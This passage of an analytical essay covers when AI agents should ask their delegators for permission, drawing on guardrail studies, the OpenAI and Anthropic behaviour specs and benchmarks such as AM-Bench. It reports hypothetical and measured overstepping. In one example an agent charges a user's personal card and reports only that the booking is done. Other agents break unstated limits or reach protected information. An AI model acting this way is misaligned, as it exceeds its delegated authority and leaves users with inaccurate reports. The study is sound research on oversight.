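A threshold of 95% is therefore enough for some decisions and far too low for others. It is more useful as a reason to hold back than as a reason to act. If 95% of people want their backups left alone, and the other 5% would lose 20 worth of space, the agent can leave the backups alone without asking. If 95% are happy to have their backups deleted, but the other 5% would lose 200, it should ask first. The limits in the universalist's core mostly require an agent to hold back, so mistakes about them often do the delegator little harm.

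An agent can also reduce $L$. If it moves files to an archive she can restore them from, the loss from a mistake might fall from 200 to 20, and the agent no longer needs to ask. But the rule assumes that she knows the answer. If she makes one up to get back to work, the agent has interrupted her and learned very little.

### Forty questions

Delegated tasks often have many steps. Suppose a task has forty, and at each step there is a 5% chance that the delegator objects, with a loss of 50 if she does. Asking her about a step prevents an expected loss of 2.5 but causes a loss of 2, so under the rule the agent asks every time. The forty questions cause a total loss of 80 and prevent an expected loss of 100.

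This calculation assumes that she reads the fortieth question as carefully as the first. Suppose instead that her chance of reading each question is 5% lower than for the one before, and that she approves whatever she hasn't read. The $n$th question then prevents an expected loss of

$$2.5 \times 0.95^{\,n-1}$$

This is more than 2 only for the first five questions. If the agent asks all forty, she reads about 17 of them and avoids a loss of about 44, but the interruptions still cause her a loss of 80. The rate of decline is made up, and real people may tire faster or more slowly, but any decline makes later questions less useful.

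Trivial questions also make her less likely to read the important ones. If the agent asks about the backups at step 36, after 35 questions about file names, there is only a 17% chance that she reads the question. The agent should therefore save its questions for the steps where $pL$ is highest, which requires looking ahead before it starts. It could show her one list instead of interrupting her forty times, although it may be unable to identify all the locked or shared files at the start.

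It is equally difficult to decide when a guardrail, a program that examines each action an agent proposes before it takes effect, should interrupt. For example, a guardrail should stop an agent that is about to send Daniel $30 when the user asked to request $30 from him. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) tests its own guardrail, which looks for evidence that the agent has picked the right tool, the right settings and the only plausible reading of the request. The paper compares this guardrail with a language model that simply judges whether the action is acceptable.

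On a set of workplace tasks, the simple judge missed 32.4% of the runs in which the agent departed from the user's intent and interrupted 31.2% of the runs that succeeded. The new guardrail missed 18.7% and interrupted 13.0%. If one run in twenty goes wrong, then out of 1,000 runs the simple judge would stop 34 of the 50 bad ones and interrupt 296 good ones, while the new guardrail would stop 41 bad runs and interrupt 124 good ones. Three in four of the new guardrail's interruptions would therefore come during runs that were going to succeed. Some of these would still be sensible, because an agent should ask before risking a large loss even if its guess about the user's intent is right. But users who learn that the answer is usually yes tend to stop reading the requests.

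### Learning one person's wishes

An agent that remembers its delegator's decisions can ask fewer questions. Wu and colleagues' model predicted people's permissions correctly about 85% of the time when given their earlier decisions. At that rate, an agent would still misjudge about six steps in forty.

Some of these misjudgments give the agent more freedom than its delegator intended. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to book her flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent uses her personal card, which is saved on the booking page, and tells her only that it has booked the flight. It has treated permission to book as permission to choose how to pay. In a variation, she agrees to use her own card once. The agent suggests it again on later trips, and she accepts because it is convenient. She approves every payment,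 but soon she is regularly paying her employer's bills and claiming the money back.

Long and Chilton invented these cases to illustrate an argument and have no data on how often they happen. They suggest letting users see and edit the preferences an agent has stored, and having the agent revisit earlier choices when circumstances change, for instance by offering to switch back once the company account is available.

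Tired users make it harder to learn from approvals. Suppose an agent thinks an office worker is equally likely to mind or not mind it emptying her recycle bin, and she approves three requests in a row. If people who don't mind approve 90% of requests and people who do mind approve 10%, each approval multiplies the odds that she doesn't mind by nine. After three, the agent should be 99.9% sure. But if people who mind approve 60% of requests because they have stopped reading them, each approval multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the agent should be just 77% sure. An agent that asks too often and learns from the answers could therefore infer permissions that nobody meant to give.

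An agent can also do harm by correctly learning what someone wants and acting on it. The more it learns about the office worker, the more certain it becomes that she would like her colleague's videos gone. In Köbis and colleagues' die game, people cheated more when a vague request was enough. A delegator whose agent has learned that she doesn't mind padded expense claims wouldn't need to make even a vague request.

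### Limits that no delegator can lift

To protect the colleague, a designer needs a limit that holds whatever the delegator wants. Delegators don't have to share the intention behind this limit, and it does the most good when the delegator lacks that intention. Its justification has to come from the people it protects.

Fixed limits also stop people who have good reasons to cross them. If an agent may never delete another person's files, the office worker can't use it to clear out the folder of someone who left the firm last year. Suppose a share $h$ of the requests to cross a limit would each do harm $H$ to somebody else, while the rest would each bring a benefit $B$, and the agent can't tell which is which. A limit without exceptions is better than no limit when

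$$hH > (1-h)B$$

If one request in 100 is harmful, refusing them all is justified only if the harm is more than 99 times the benefit of a harmless request. That is plausible for help with a biological weapon, but much less plausible for deleting a colleague's videos. A narrower limit would often work better for the videos, such as "delete another person's files only with the permission of that person or the firm". The delegator still couldn't lift this limit, but the colleague or the firm could.

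*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives similar reasons for having rules. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to rules, since rules fail to anticipate every situation. It thinks rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. The inequality above leaves out the last reason because it treats $h$ as fixed. If people learn that an agent will delete a colleague's files for anyone with a good enough story, more of them will try this, and $h$ will rise.

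### How OpenAI and Anthropic combine the four

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that a model should follow instructions from users and developers unless they fall into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer reply. Those categories work as fixed limits. To reduce the damage from mistakes, OpenAI also wants a model to control side effects, stay within bounds, express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that agents should fill in the details of incomplete instructions while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI has therefore included something close to two of the universalist's limits, on side effects and on authority, in its general rules for model behavior. But the office worker's agent would still have to settle what "old" means before it could tell whether erasing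 the lease is a side effect.

In 2025, OpenAI also described pilot studies in which around 1,000 members of the public reviewed models' behaviour and proposed rules. Their early comments led to some changes in the Model Spec, but OpenAI said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Even with a representative sample, each rule could have majority support while nobody wants the whole set.

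The defaults also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 18, 2026 update to the Model Spec on relationships between teenagers and AI models, questions with false premises, and clarity about a model's capabilities and limits, with some smaller changes. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update, dated October 29. A delegator used to what her agent does when she says nothing may not notice when a new version behaves differently.

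Anthropic wants Claude to respect "background desiderata", implicit standards that a user might not mention even when asked to explain her goals. For example, someone who wants help with a program probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them, which limits side effects. Anthropic also warns against reading a request too literally or too liberally. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want new content.

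Anthropic sets the outer bounds on Claude's behaviour, the companies that build products with Claude can adjust its defaults within those bounds, and users can adjust them further if the companies allow it. Users also have some entitlements that the companies can't override. There are a few things Claude should never do, such as giving significant help with a bioweapons attack. Claude also gives some milder protection to people it isn't acting for. When it negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

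Anthropic also wants Claude to ask for clarification in cases of "genuine ambiguity". Taken alone, this covers fewer cases than the rule about expected loss. The office worker's request isn't ambiguous about her backups, since it doesn't mention them. An agent could be 98% sure that she doesn't mind losing them and still have good reason to ask, because a 2% chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of 4, while interrupting her is a loss of only 2. However, Anthropic also treats excessive caution as a real risk and says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

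### What agents do when nobody states the limits

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when an instruction is incomplete. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions for a folder or transcribing audio. One version gave the agent all the information it needed. The others made the goal, the context or the limits ambiguous, or left them out. Five models each ran in four harnesses, which are programs that manage a model's context and its use of tools. Three attempts at every combination gave 20,160 runs.

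The table shows what happened when only the limits were unclear:

| Limits | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Completion fell by an average of 2.1 percentage points across the ambiguous and missing versions, while compliance fell by 73.0. A delegator who checked only whether the agent had finished would have noticed little difference.

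Huang and colleagues scored the agents against limits that nobody had told them about, so the 4.7% doesn't measure disobedience. It also doesn't show that the agents ignored what any sensible person would have assumed. A human assistant might have guessed the missing limit in one scheduling task, which was a ban on access to certain information, but the researchers report no comparison with people. They had also given the agents tools that reached protected information or broke the task's limits. None of the 2,880 runs with missing limits both finished the task and kept to the limits, so some of the limits may have been practically impossible to guess.

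The agents tested almost always kept to limits they had in writing. This is encouraging for universalists, because a designer can write any limit that nearly all delegators share into every agent's standing instructions. Limits on which people differ are harder to include, so the agent has to ask about them.

Agents seldom asked questions when their instructions were incomplete. They asked in only about one in ten of these runs in three of the four harnesses, and in about one in four in the fourth. Nobody answered their questions during the test, so Huang and colleagues estimated how the runs would have gone if each question had brought complete information. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the limits were missing. This is probably because an agent can finish a task without knowing the limits but not without knowing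 the goal. Agents that ask only when they are stuck will therefore fail to ask most of the questions they should about permission.

Sometimes asking wouldn't help, because the delegator doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose checkout page keeps timing out. She asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. According to the records, most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a module that did only what she asked would charge customers twice. Hardly any shop owner wants that, but she didn't know it could happen, so she had no reason to rule it out.

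Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project, and the rest presumably had to come from the user or from trying out the result.

In one study, eight leading models attempted 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover by reading the files and running experiments. The opening instruction covered at most two of the five. The models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with this instruction than with a full specification. Prompting a model to treat the instruction as evidence of what the task required, instead of carrying it out literally, raised its score by 16 to 34 points. Most of the remaining failures came from poor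 use of evidence. For example, some agents never opened the record that would have shown them what was required. Disagreement between people can't explain these failures, because every requirement had a single correct answer that could be found in the project.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find out what a user wanted by talking to her when her first request was vague. A language model played the user. In one case, she wanted a particular toy excavator but began by saying that she needed something to keep "him" busy. After each exchange, the model being tested ranked 15 candidate tasks by how likely each was to be what she wanted.

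When the models stopped asking questions and committed to a task, they ranked the right one first in an average of 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks. Guessing would have been right about 7% of the time, and humans in the same setting reached 48%. The models differed widely. On the command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 61% and GPT-5.4 nano only 7%. GPT-5.4 usually committed after one or two turns. Dai and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or as low as possible, so these results may understate what the models could do.

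The scoring puts a number on the cost of interrupting someone. If the right task has rank $r$ when the model commits after $T$ turns, the score is

$$1.5\left(1 - \frac{r-1}{14}\right) - 0.02\,T$$

Moving the right task up one place adds about 0.107 to the score, and each extra turn subtracts 0.02, so five extra turns still raise the score if they move the task up one place. Someone buying a toy on her phone might weigh those five turns much more heavily. Dai and colleagues trained a model with a score of this form, using different numbers. A model trained this way learns its trainers' view of how much a user's time is worth, and its users will disagree about that too.

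### When delegation is rational anyway

Despite these results, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be reasonable for an office worker to delegate to an agent that doesn't understand her perfectly. She would be right to wait for perfect understanding if she meant to hand over every decision she might ever face.

They compare agents by how accurate their beliefs are, how closely their aims match the delegator's, and what they call reach, the range of actions open to them. Let $k$ stand for everything the agent believes and wants. The delegator values an action $a$ at $u(a)$, and the agent values it at $V_k(a)$. She can rationally hand over any decision whatever only if, for every $k$ she considers possible and every pair of actions $a$ and $b$,

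$$\mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid k] > \mathbb{E}[u(b) \mid k] \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_k[V_k(a)] > \mathbb{E}_k[V_k(b)]$$

The agent must prefer $a$ to $b$ whenever the person delegating the task would prefer $a$ to $b$ after learning what the agent believes and wants. If the two differ on even one pair, such as emptying the recycle bin and leaving it full, some task will offer exactly that choice and the agent will get it wrong. The proof assumes that both maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues accept that AI systems seldom do, but expect the problem to be harder with less orderly systems.

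Delegating one kind of task requires much less. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, and each faces a box with an uncertain payoff, which they can open or leave shut. Alice can reach three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. She would leave the last one shut and get nothing from it, so if she is equally likely to face any of the three, she can expect about 0.67. Bob can also reach two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5 on average, so he can expect 1.9. Even if Bob charges a fee of 1, which is a small misalignment between them, Alice does better by letting him choose, because she can then expect 0.9.

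The same reasoning applies to the office worker. Suppose an agent saves her an hour's work, worth 10 to her, but has a 5% chance of erasing something she wanted to keep. If she values it at 100, she gains 5 on average by delegating and should do so. If she values it at 300, she loses 5 on average and should do the job herself. She could therefore reasonably trust an agent with her old meeting notes but not with her tax records.

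Longer reach can also make things worse, as Herrmann and colleagues point out, because it may include terrible options. An agent with administrator rights can free up more space than one without them, but it can also destroy far more. Limiting its reach may therefore help more than improving its understanding of her. If a mistake loses her 300, cutting the risk from 5% to 2% turns her average loss of 5 into an average gain of 4. If the agent can only move files to an archive, and a mistake loses her 20, she gains 9 on average even at a 5% risk.
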